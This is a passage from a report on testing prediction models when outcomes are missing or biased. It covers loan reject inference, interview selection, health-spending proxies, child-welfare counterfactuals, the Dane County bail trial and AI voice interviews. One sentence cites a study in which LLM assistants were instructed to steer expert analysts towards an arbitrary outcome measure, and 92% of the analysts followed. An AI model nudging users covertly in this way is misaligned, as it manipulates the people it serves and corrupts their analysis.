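For example, if m is 2%, two-thirds of applicants have no loan, a is 1 and b is 1.5, the range is 2% to 2.7%. The researchers then calculate the range of AUCs or errors possible within these limits.

They tried this on 372,346 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, submitted between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. A credit score trained on the funded loans had an AUC of 0.637, assuming applicants without loans would have defaulted as often as similar borrowers. If they would have defaulted up to 1.5 times as often, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. That range is about twice as wide as the gap in AUC between LightGBM and Gemma-2-9B in the LendingClub test described earlier. The same missing outcomes would affect both models, so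 the width of the range doesn't by itself show that their order is uncertain, but neither AUC can be assumed to hold for all applicants.

Even these limits may be too narrow. The researchers set the lower multiple at 1, which assumes that people without loans were no safer than similar borrowers. But some people had no loan because they turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for better terms elsewhere, and they may have been good risks.

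A tester can report the multiple at which a conclusion would change, instead of choosing one multiple. In the Australian data, the score's average squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with higher incomes. This gap could disappear only if the tester allowed for applicants without loans defaulting at least 1.69 times as often as similar borrowers. A reader who finds a multiple that high implausible can accept that the gap is real.

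The gap is still weak evidence that the score disadvantages poorer applicants. If 2% of borrowers default, predicting a 2% chance of default for everyone gives an average squared error of about 0.02. So errors of 0.136 and 0.169 suggest that the score's probabilities were badly wrong, or that the test sample contained many more defaulters than the full file. The score's AUC was about the same for both income groups.

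The hidden difference can also affect who gets a loan. The researchers built a more cautious score, which assumed that applicants without loans could be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank approved only the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would change its decision on 10.1% of all applications.

### What can be proved without an assumption

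Bounds are often too wide to measure a model's accuracy, but they can sometimes show that one rule is better than another. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove this in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a draft dated October 14, 2026. They assume the case most favourable to the existing algorithm, where every missing outcome would have matched its decision. If another rule still makes fewer errors in that case, it will make fewer whatever the missing outcomes are.

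The same reasoning works for the bank with 1,000 applicants. Suppose a new rule keeps all the bank's refusals and also refuses 20 of its borrowers, 12 of whom defaulted. In the best case for the bank, all 400 people it refused would have defaulted, so its only errors are the 60 defaults among its loans. The new rule makes 56 errors, because it avoids 12 defaults but refuses 8 people who repaid. If some of the 400 would have repaid, both rules gain the same number of errors, so the new rule still makes four fewer. The model that exchanges 150 applicants for another 150 can't pass this test, because it makes 300 errors in the bank's best case.

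Liu and colleagues go further by requiring the new rule to be more accurate for each of two groups without widening the difference in their approval rates. If a rule can improve on the existing algorithm in this way, they show how to construct the one with the largest guaranteed improvement. Approval rates don't depend on the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also notes, so the tester can measure the difference in approval rates exactly. Comparing the groups' error rates would also require the outcomes of refused applicants.

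The theory can now extract more from incomplete records. But to measure the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness exactly, Liu and colleagues still need overlap and outcomes that are missing at random, the same conditions that reject inference needs. They have not yet released their software or applied the methods to real data.

### Choosing whom to interview

Employers have the same problem at each stage of hiring, because they don't learn how a rejected applicant would have done at the next one. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examines the first stage, choosing whom to interview, using applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The outcome was whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. Like the outcomes in the earlier hiring tests, this depends partly on the employer's own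 decision.

The researchers tested two algorithms. One chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. The researchers call this exploration because interviewing such applicants may be worse for the company at first but can improve later choices.

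Among people the company interviewed, those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. A measure of how likely human recruiters were to select someone was almost unrelated to hiring, and if anything negatively related. But these comparisons leave out everyone the recruiters rejected.

To include applicants who were refused an interview, the researchers gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the company rarely interviewed. For example, if one in five applicants with a certain background got an interview, each of those interviewed counted as five people. The researchers estimated that the company would hire 32% of the people chosen by the first algorithm, 27% of those chosen by the exploring algorithm, and 10% of those chosen by recruiters.

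Like reject inference, this weighting assumes that recruiters had no useful information missing from the data. That is more plausible here than in court, because the recruiters saw largely the same résumés as the algorithms and did not meet the applicants. The company also assigned applicants at random to screeners, some stricter than others. The people chosen by strict screeners did no better in later rounds, which suggests that screeners were not good at spotting talent the data didn't show.

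The algorithms differed more in whom they chose. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview. The first algorithm would have reduced that share to 4.2%, and the exploring one would have raised it to 24.3%. An employer that judged the algorithms only by their hiring rates would miss this difference.

The test could not show the full effect of exploration, because the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom the company had interviewed. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of workers. For these workers, the algorithms' scores correlated more positively with both measures than did the scores of a model trained to copy recruiters. However, the group was highly selected, so restriction of range could affect these correlations.

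### Approving a few refused applicants at random

The direct remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. If the bank lends to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, those applicants should resemble the ones it still refuses, even in ways that nobody recorded, so the bank no longer has to assume anything about hidden differences between the two groups.

Suppose the bank lends to 30 of the 150 applicants whom only the model would approve, chosen by lottery, and 4 default. The best estimate is that 20 of the 150 would default, which gives the model a default rate of 8.3%. With only 30 loans, the true default rate in this group could plausibly be from 4% to 31%, so the bank still can't be confident that it is below 20%, the rate at which the model and the bank perform equally well. More lottery loans would narrow this range, but more ordinary approvals wouldn't help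 because they would still exclude this group.

The 26 borrowers who repay would earn the bank 13,000 and the 4 defaults would cost it 20,000, so the lottery would lose 7,000. If the estimate is right, replacing the bank's decisions with the model's would gain 55,000 for every 1,000 applicants. The bank can limit the lottery's cost by including only applicants for whom its decision differs from the model's. Including all 400 refused applicants would probably cost more, but would also let the bank test future models that choose different people.

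A default may also harm borrowers by leaving them with debt and a damaged credit record. In bail, people released by lottery could commit new crimes against others. A court would find it hard to justify such releases when its judges considered the defendants dangerous, which is one reason that bail researchers rely on existing differences between judges. Much less is at stake in an extra interview, so an employer can more easily interview a few randomly chosen applicants.

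A lender that regularly retrains its model would also need to keep running the lottery. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model learns only from the people it accepts, all of whom have good outcomes. Retraining on those cases pushes the model to its most extreme setting, because the data contain no cases that could show it is wrong. If decisions also change people's later behaviour, as the paper allows, even a lottery shows only what happens under the policy in force at the time.

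## When the recorded outcome is the wrong standard

Even with an accurate outcome for every case, a test can favour the wrong model. The recorded outcome may measure something other than the decision's goal, the decision may have changed the outcome, or a sound decision may have turned out badly by chance.

### Spending in place of health

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. They often use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such algorithm that affects millions of people. The hospital they worked with automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th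 percentile.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and testing it against recorded spending would have shown no racial bias. Its predictions were about equally accurate for the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in the study. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

At the score needed for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that obstacles such as transport, work and distrust of doctors kept some Black patients from getting care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm didn't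 use race, so removing race from its inputs could not have solved the problem.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement corrected little of this gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, about the same share as if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

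The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all spending in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
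| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that tested these models on how well they predicted spending would pick the one that found the least illness. An LLM that judged health needs well from patients' notes could score poorly on that test for the same reason.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training the model on a mixture of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the method, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

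### Arrests, ratings and foster care

Arrests can be the wrong standard when a court wants to measure crime. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two districts commit a crime each year, and the police arrest half the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are 5% and 2.5%. A model that rates people in the first district as twice as risky would be perfectly calibrated on arrests, even though people in both districts are equally likely to commit a crime. Collecting more arrest records would not reveal the error.

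Employers face this problem with supervisors' ratings, which are subject to race and gender bias, as Obermeyer and colleagues note. If a manager rates women lower than men for equally good work, a model can score as more accurate by predicting lower ratings for women. The employer can check for this if it also has a record with different faults, such as sales. A model that predicts both ratings and sales is more likely to be predicting actual performance.

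Sometimes no recorded outcome closely matches the purpose of the decision. Child-abuse hotline workers decide whether a report needs investigation by judging whether the child is at risk. Existing tools have instead predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that a family may need help even when there is no reason to remove the child. They found cases that hotline workers treated as high-risk but that models trained on foster placements missed.

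They propose training the model on the workers' decisions where the workers appear to agree, and on the recorded outcome elsewhere. This made the model more precise on the cases it had been missing. Like the similar method for refused applicants, it goes wrong if the workers share a prejudice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't show whether they do.

### Families who look safe because someone helped them

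Child-welfare records can mislead even if the outcome is well chosen, because an investigation may lead to counselling or other services that make the family safer. The file then shows how the family fared with help, but the hotline worker needs to know what would happen without it. Unlike the refused loan applicants in the previous section, every family has a recorded outcome, but for some families it shows what happened after an investigation rather than what would have happened without one.

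Statisticians describe this using potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone took that decision. Let X be the facts on file, Y the recorded outcome and Y(0) the outcome without intervention. There are two quantities a model might estimate:

- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome, under past practice, for cases with the facts X.
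- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome those cases would have had if nobody had intervened.

Suppose a hotline receives 200 reports, half of them about families with a history of addiction. The recorded outcome is whether someone reports the family again within six months.

| | History of addiction | No such history |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 90, of whom 9 were reported again | 10, of whom 1 was reported again |
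| Not investigated | 10, of whom 6 were reported again | 90, of whom 18 were reported again |
| Recorded rate, E[Y \| X] | 15% | 19% |
| Rate without investigation, E[Y(0) \| X] | 60% | 20% |

If nobody investigates, families with a history of addiction are three times as likely as the others to be reported again. But a model trained on all 200 records predicts that they are slightly safer, because workers recognised the danger and acted on it, preventing most of the repeat reports. If the agency followed the model and stopped investigating these families, repeat reports among them would rise from 15 to 60.

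An ordinary backtest would not reveal the mistake. Scored against the recorded outcomes, the misleading model has an AUC of 0.54, while a model that correctly ranks families with a history of addiction as riskier has an AUC of 0.46, worse than guessing. Scored against what would happen without investigation, the misleading model's AUC is 0.29 and the correct model's is 0.71.

### Learning from the cases nobody treated

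The usual fix is to train the model only on families that nobody investigated. In the example, 6 of the 10 with a history of addiction and 18 of the 90 others were reported again, which gives the correct rates of 60% and 20%.

Testing the model only on those families is not enough, though, because they are unusual. Only 10 of the 100 have a history of addiction, compared with half of all callers' families, and the better model's AUC among the 100 is 0.60 instead of 0.71. The tester can restore the original mix by weighting the cases, as Li and colleagues did with interviewed applicants. Each of the 10 families then counts as 10, and each of the other 90 as about 1.1. A model can also be trained on the weighted cases.

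Both approaches need the same two assumptions as reject inference. The first, here called conditional ignorability, is that families with identical records would have fared alike without investigation. It fails if a worker opens an investigation because of something in the caller's voice that isn't recorded in the file. The second, overlap, is that some families with each kind of record were not investigated. If workers had investigated all 100 families with a history of addiction, there would be no data for estimating the 60%.

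In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) compared two models using more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained one model on all the calls and the other only on calls that workers had not investigated. The model trained on all the calls looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes. They then used a "doubly robust" estimate, which predicts what would happen to each family without an investigation and corrects the predictions using the weighted errors on uninvestigated cases. The estimate works if either the predictions or the weights are right. On this estimate, the model trained on uninvestigated calls was better at both ranking and calibration.

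Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues checked how well each model's scores predicted which investigated children would later go into foster care. The model trained on all the calls had an AUC of 0.48, and the other had 0.62. If the county had kept investigating about half of all calls but chosen them with the first model, it would have missed nearly half of the children who went into foster care. With the second model, it would have investigated 73% of them. Foster placement is an imperfect proxy and partly reflects social workers' own views of risk, but a risk model that predicts it worse than chance is hard to defend.

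### Whether LLMs notice the problem

Analysts increasingly ask LLMs to write this kind of model. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether LLMs would choose the right quantity to estimate. They gave 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and ten sample rows, and asked for code to predict an outcome. The settings were child welfare, health care and job training. Seven versions of the prompt ranged from no guidance on method to a full specification of the target, the ignorability assumption and the procedure. Each LLM answered each version 30 times per dataset.

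The table shows how often the code used an acceptable method for estimating the outcome without intervention. The six earlier models, tested in August 2026, include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The five newer ones, tested in September, include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
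| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of how the intervention could affect outcomes and when staff would use the predictions | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| The same plain account | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full specification | Earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full specification | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could clearly already apply the method, since a few sentences of ordinary English were enough to make them use it. Without those sentences, results varied widely among models. On child welfare, Opus 5.5 used a suitable method in 24 of 30 answers. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, although it mentioned the problem in 28. Across the newer models, 57% of unguided child-welfare answers described the problem without fixing it in the code. Most of these included a warning that the predictions did not show risk without intervention, but an analyst who ran the code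 without reading the explanation would miss it.

Some of the low rates are more worrying than others. The task in the unguided prompt was to model the recorded outcome, so an LLM that did so was following the prompt literally. In the health data, only about 0.9% of records came from patients in the programme, so including them would usually change the estimates little. In the child-welfare data, workers had investigated about half of the cases. The high rate on job training may overstate how well the models do, because the dataset is famous among researchers who study this problem and the models' training data may have included text about it.

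Zhang and Coston had Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models under test, grade all the answers, and they did not run the code. On the newer models' code, the grader agreed with a human in 104 of 105 checks. Correct code can still rest on a false assumption, and the models' answers rarely mentioned this risk. When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, only 21% of the newer models' suitable answers and 2% of the earlier models' named an assumption the method needs.

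Analysts may not catch these omissions. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers instructed LLM assistants to favour a randomly assigned outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts using them chose that measure. Correcting for the effect of past decisions also leaves other faults in place. The health-care task used spending as its outcome, so even a perfect answer would repeat the error Obermeyer and colleagues found.

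### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, objects to judging decisions by their outcomes because outcomes depend partly on luck, and scoring people by them ignores what they knew and wanted. In Helzner's view, outcomes measure decision quality fairly only under strong assumptions, for instance that decision-makers have the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

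Helzner instead proposes checking whether choices are consistent with a stated standard, which requires no record of outcomes. The standard is to choose the option with the highest subjective expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability the decision-maker gives it. A statistical model estimates how closely an agent's choices follow this standard, on a scale from zero (choosing at random) to infinity (always choosing the best option). Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly to show that it could be applied to real choices.

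Consistency is a weak test for a lender, though. A loan officer who is certain that florists never repay loans, and so refuses every florist, is consistent. Only repayment records can show that the belief is false.

Those who favour outcome tests can also reply that luck averages out over many decisions. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples makes loans with a 5% chance of default, earning 500 on each loan that is repaid and losing 5,000 on each default. Each loan is worth 225 on average, but one result is almost no evidence of whether the decision was good. Over 10,000 loans with independent outcomes, the average profit per loan will usually be within about 24 of 225. A bank with years of repayment records also comes much closer to meeting Helzner's conditions than someone judging a single unusual insurance claim.

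Averaging over many loans works less well when the same events affect many borrowers. If a recession doubles the default rate to 10%, the average gain of 225 per loan becomes a loss of 50, however many loans the bank made that year. To average out recessions, the tester needs loans from many years. Comparing two models on the same loans also helps, because the same economy affects both results.

### When lender and borrower want different things

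Averaging also requires an agreed goal, which lending doesn't always have. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) gives each applicant a welfare score and a score for the lender's expected profit, so a policy can trade one off against the other.

Suppose a loan pays for a car that the borrower needs for work. Repaying it leaves her 2,000 better off, while defaulting leaves her 3,000 worse off. If her chance of default is 20%, the bank expects to lose 600 and she expects to gain 1,000. The bank should refuse her if only its profit counts. If the tester counts her money and the bank's equally, the loan is worth making, and the default risk above which the bank should refuse rises from 9.1% to 2,500/10,500, or about 24%. A model that approves many people with a 20% risk would fail a test based on profit but could pass one based on the combined total.

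A loan can also be profitable for the lender on average but harmful to the borrower. A lender that charges high fees might earn 1,000 on a repaid loan and lose only 500 on a default. With a 50% chance of default, it expects to make 250 per loan. If the borrower gains only 1,000 by repaying, because of the fees, and still loses 3,000 by defaulting, she expects to lose 1,000. With records of ten thousand such loans, an evaluator could measure the lender's profit and the borrowers' losses very precisely, but could not tell from the records which of those two measures to use in judging whether the lending was good.

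A tester can still rule out some policies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) plots each decision rule by its benefit to the decision-maker and its fairness to the people affected, and discards any rule that scores worse than another on both. But it offers "no principled solution" for choosing among the rest. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) builds a similar choice into a mortgage model designed to keep defaults low and distribute benefits fairly among applicants.

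Requiring similar approval rates for different groups is not a substitute for measuring welfare. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* used US credit scores from 2003 to work out the welfare scores that such a rule implies. Only applicants within a limited range of the profit-maximising cutoff had nonzero scores, so the rule in effect ignored how a loan would affect everyone else.

A repayment file doesn't record borrowers' welfare. Someone who skips meals to repay counts as a success, and someone who defaults on a car loan counts as a failure even if the car got her a better job. To measure how loans affect borrowers, the tester would need other records, such as later earnings and bankruptcies, for both borrowers and similar people who did not get a loan.

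## Randomised trials of AI in bail and hiring

A randomised trial provides the comparison group that ordinary records lack. If researchers show a judge an algorithm's advice in a random half of cases, the defendants in the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If the judge's decisions then differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the advice is the likely cause.

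What a trial can show depends on what the researchers randomise. There are three separate questions:

- Does the AI alone decide better than people? To test this directly, researchers would have to let the AI decide a random share of cases.
- Do people decide better with the AI's advice? Here the researchers show the advice in a random share of cases, and people decide all of them.
- Does the AI gather better information for people to judge? For example, an AI interviews a random share of job applicants, and recruiters decide whom to hire.

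An AI could give accurate advice that has no effect because people ignore it, or interview candidates well but judge their answers poorly. People made the final decisions in all the trials below, so the evidence on AI deciding alone is indirect.

### The Dane County bail trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool meant to inform this decision, rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and flags a risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. A fixed formula converts these results into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

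For two and a half years, the court received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for half of eligible defendants (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (PNAS, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge saw the PSA in 948 cases and not in the other 943, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. The table uses counts from the 2024 preprint and treats a signature bond as release.

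| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, PSA recommended release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 284 cases (30.1%) without seeing the PSA and in 232 cases (24.5%) with it. Seeing the PSA therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge released 705 people in each group, so the PSA didn't make the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient overall.

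The researchers count two kinds of error. A false positive is imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime if released, and a false negative is releasing someone who then commits one. Showing judges the PSA did not significantly change the rate of either error, or of the two combined. The researchers also found no significant change when they analysed men and women separately, or white and non-white defendants. The preprint reports similar results for missed court dates and violent crimes.

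The advice may still have been useful. If a quarter of the people released committed a new crime, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on the combined error rate. Even if the PSA only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, and every change corrected a wrong decision, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 points, which the trial could easily have missed.

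The analysis also uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report.

### How the unknown errors cancel out

The researchers could calculate the difference between the judge's error rates in the two groups, but not either rate itself, because nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released.

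Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 750 in each. Let T be the number in each group who would commit no new crime if released. T is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences.

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 620 |
| Released, new crime (false negatives) | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail, would have committed no new crime (false positives) | T − 600 | T − 620 |
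| Total errors | T − 450 | T − 490 |

If T is 700, the judge's error rate is 25% without the PSA and 21% with it. If T is 800, the rates are 35% and 31%. The true rates could be anywhere in a wide range, but the PSA reduces errors by 4 percentage points whatever T is.

In general, let TN be the share of defendants who are released and commit no new crime, and let FP and FN be the shares of false positives and false negatives. Everyone who would behave well is either released or given cash bail, so TN + FP equals the same total in both groups. Subtracting one group from the other gives

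FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with).

The left side is unobservable, but the right side comes straight from the records. If a false positive is c times as bad as a false negative, the change in the total cost of errors is

FN(with) − FN(without) + c × [TN(without) − TN(with)].

The argument doesn't assume anything about why the judge set cash bail, which is its main advantage over methods that estimate outcomes from similar defendants. It does assume that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a defendant behaved differently because the judge told him the tool had rated him dangerous, T would no longer be the same in both groups. The argument also assumes that the judge's experience with the PSA doesn't influence decisions in cases where the judge doesn't see it. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

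The method is also limited because it scores each decision only against what the defendant would do if released. If someone would commit a crime whether or not the judge set cash bail, the method counts cash bail as correct, even though it doesn't prevent the crime. Cash bail also differs from detention because some defendants pay it and go free.

### Bounds for an algorithm deciding alone

The PSA never decided a case by itself, but researchers can use its recommendations to put limits on how much better or worse than the judge it would have done. When the two agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the records show which was right. Among the disagreements, the outcome is missing only when the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended release.

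In the group where the judge did not see the PSA, there were 195 disagreements with a known outcome and 89 without one. Suppose 49 of the 195 committed a new crime. If the PSA had decided, it would have avoided those 49 false negatives but added 146 false positives. The effect of the other 89 cases depends on what those people would have done if released:

| Change if the PSA replaced the judge | None of the 89 would commit a new crime | All of the 89 would commit a new crime |
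|---|---|---|
| False negatives | −49 | +40 |
| False positives | +57 | +146 |
| All errors | +8 | +186 |

In this example, the PSA would certainly set unnecessary cash bail more often, but it could increase or reduce the number of released people who commit new crimes. Data from the group in which the judge saw the PSA can narrow the range further, because the judge agreed with the PSA more often there and a smaller share of cases lacks the outcome needed for the comparison. Because the two groups are alike on average, that information applies to both.

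The actual bounds show a similar pattern. The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, while the difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. For new crimes, the results favour the judge if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, they are inconclusive. So a reader who thinks a new crime is worse than unnecessary cash bail can't conclude from this result that the judge did better. The evidence against the PSA is stronger for violent crimes, where the results favour the judge even if a false positive is only 0.35 times as bad as a false negative.

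The same method can test an AI that had no part in the trial. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, the facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives.

This is weak evidence about current LLMs. Llama 3 was prompted to give its decision before its explanation, so it could not write out its reasoning first. It also had none of the other information available at the hearing. The data and code are public, so a tester could get a newer model's decisions on the same cases and calculate new bounds without running another trial. The tester would first need to check for contamination.

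The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should see the PSA. The best simple rule they found was to show it only when the risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set. This would reduce the judge's error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Other evidence on advice to judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory experiment they cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but still considerably less accurate than the algorithm's own.

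Studies outside the laboratory are somewhat more favourable, but many are less reliable than a trial. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but it rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias. For instance, a court may change other policies when it adopts a risk tool, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects.

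The review found no sign that judges rely on these tools too heavily. In Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, the influence of its recommendations declined over time. The same study estimated that following the tool consistently would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration, but slightly increased reoffending.

### Why simulations on past bail data look more promising

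The Dane County result is discouraging compared with the simulations described earlier. In those, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm did better than New York's judges, and the algorithm that Angelova and colleagues studied did better than most of the judges who could override it. The results could differ for several reasons, and the existing evidence isn't enough to tell how much each one matters.

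The most obvious explanation is that the simulations let an algorithm make the decisions, while the trial only gave the judge advice. Advice can't improve decisions much if it changes few of them. This explains why the advice had little effect, but not why the PSA alone also compared poorly with the judge.

Part of that second result may be due to the PSA's threshold. In the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and the judge set cash bail for 25%. A harsher rule will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks defendants well. The simulations avoid this problem by comparing the algorithm and the judges at the same release rate. If the PSA had recommended cash bail for only the riskiest 25%, the comparison might have been closer.

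The algorithms also differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on many local cases, while the PSA is a short formula whose weights appear to be rounded from a logistic regression. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because logistic regression also did better than the judges in the New York simulation.

Alternatively, the simulations may be too optimistic because judges recognised dangers that are missing from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues still found a benefit under harsher assumptions that allowed for this, so this explanation is also unlikely to account for the whole gap.

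The trial covered only Dane County, and its judge may have been unusually good, like the minority of judges who did better than the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study. The outcomes also differed. The main outcome in New York was a missed court date, while the main analysis in Dane County used new crimes, which may be harder for an algorithm to predict, or easier for a judge, than missed court dates.

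A later study of the New York data suggests that an algorithm may be most useful when it replaces only some of the judges' decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. The result of replacing all their decisions depended on how one valued the different outcomes.

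### Job interviews by a voice agent

In hiring, researchers have randomised who conducts the interview. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. These were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

An AI voice agent built on a proprietary LLM interviewed some applicants, and human recruiters interviewed others. A third group could choose either, and about 80% chose the AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Zhao and Wei report that the main comparison, which excludes the third group, covers 53,660 applications.

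According to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the AI voice agent followed a script with the same questions and follow-up strategies that human interviewers used. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview transcript and audio and the applicant's standardised test results. The experiment is therefore evidence that an AI can gather useful information, but it did not test whether an AI can choose whom to hire.

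Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human. Chicago Booth reports that they were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there 30 days later. These are relative increases, so if recruiters made offers to 10% of applicants after human interviews, they would make offers to 11.2% after AI interviews.

The rise in retention could reflect more hiring rather than better choices by recruiters. An employer that hires more people will normally have more people still working there a month later, even if it has lowered its standards. The share of new workers who stayed is a better measure of recruiters' choices. Chicago Booth says this share was 6% higher in the AI group, but that is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If starts rose by 18% and the number who stayed rose by 17%, new workers in the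 two groups were about equally likely to stay.

Even an equal retention rate would be a good result for the AI, because recruiters hired more people from a similar pool. It would suggest that human interviews had led them to reject some suitable applicants, though thirty days is a short time over which to measure retention.

Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired, but the employer had productivity records for only some of them. If good workers were more or less likely than bad ones to have records, the comparison could be misleading. Finding no decline is also a weaker result than finding an improvement.

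Judging by the transcripts, AI interviews may help because they are more consistent than human interviews but still adapt to each applicant's answers. This was associated with gathering more information relevant to hiring. Applicants can be hard to compare when many recruiters ask questions differently, and using a single AI agent reduces those differences.

Offers may also have risen because recruiters were more generous to applicants whom the AI had interviewed. Recruiters reviewed the audio, so they could presumably tell whether a person or an AI had asked the questions. Such generosity would increase offers even if the AI interviews were no more informative. The retention results make this less worrying, because recruiters who were too generous would probably have hired more people who soon left.

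### AI interview reports for recruiters

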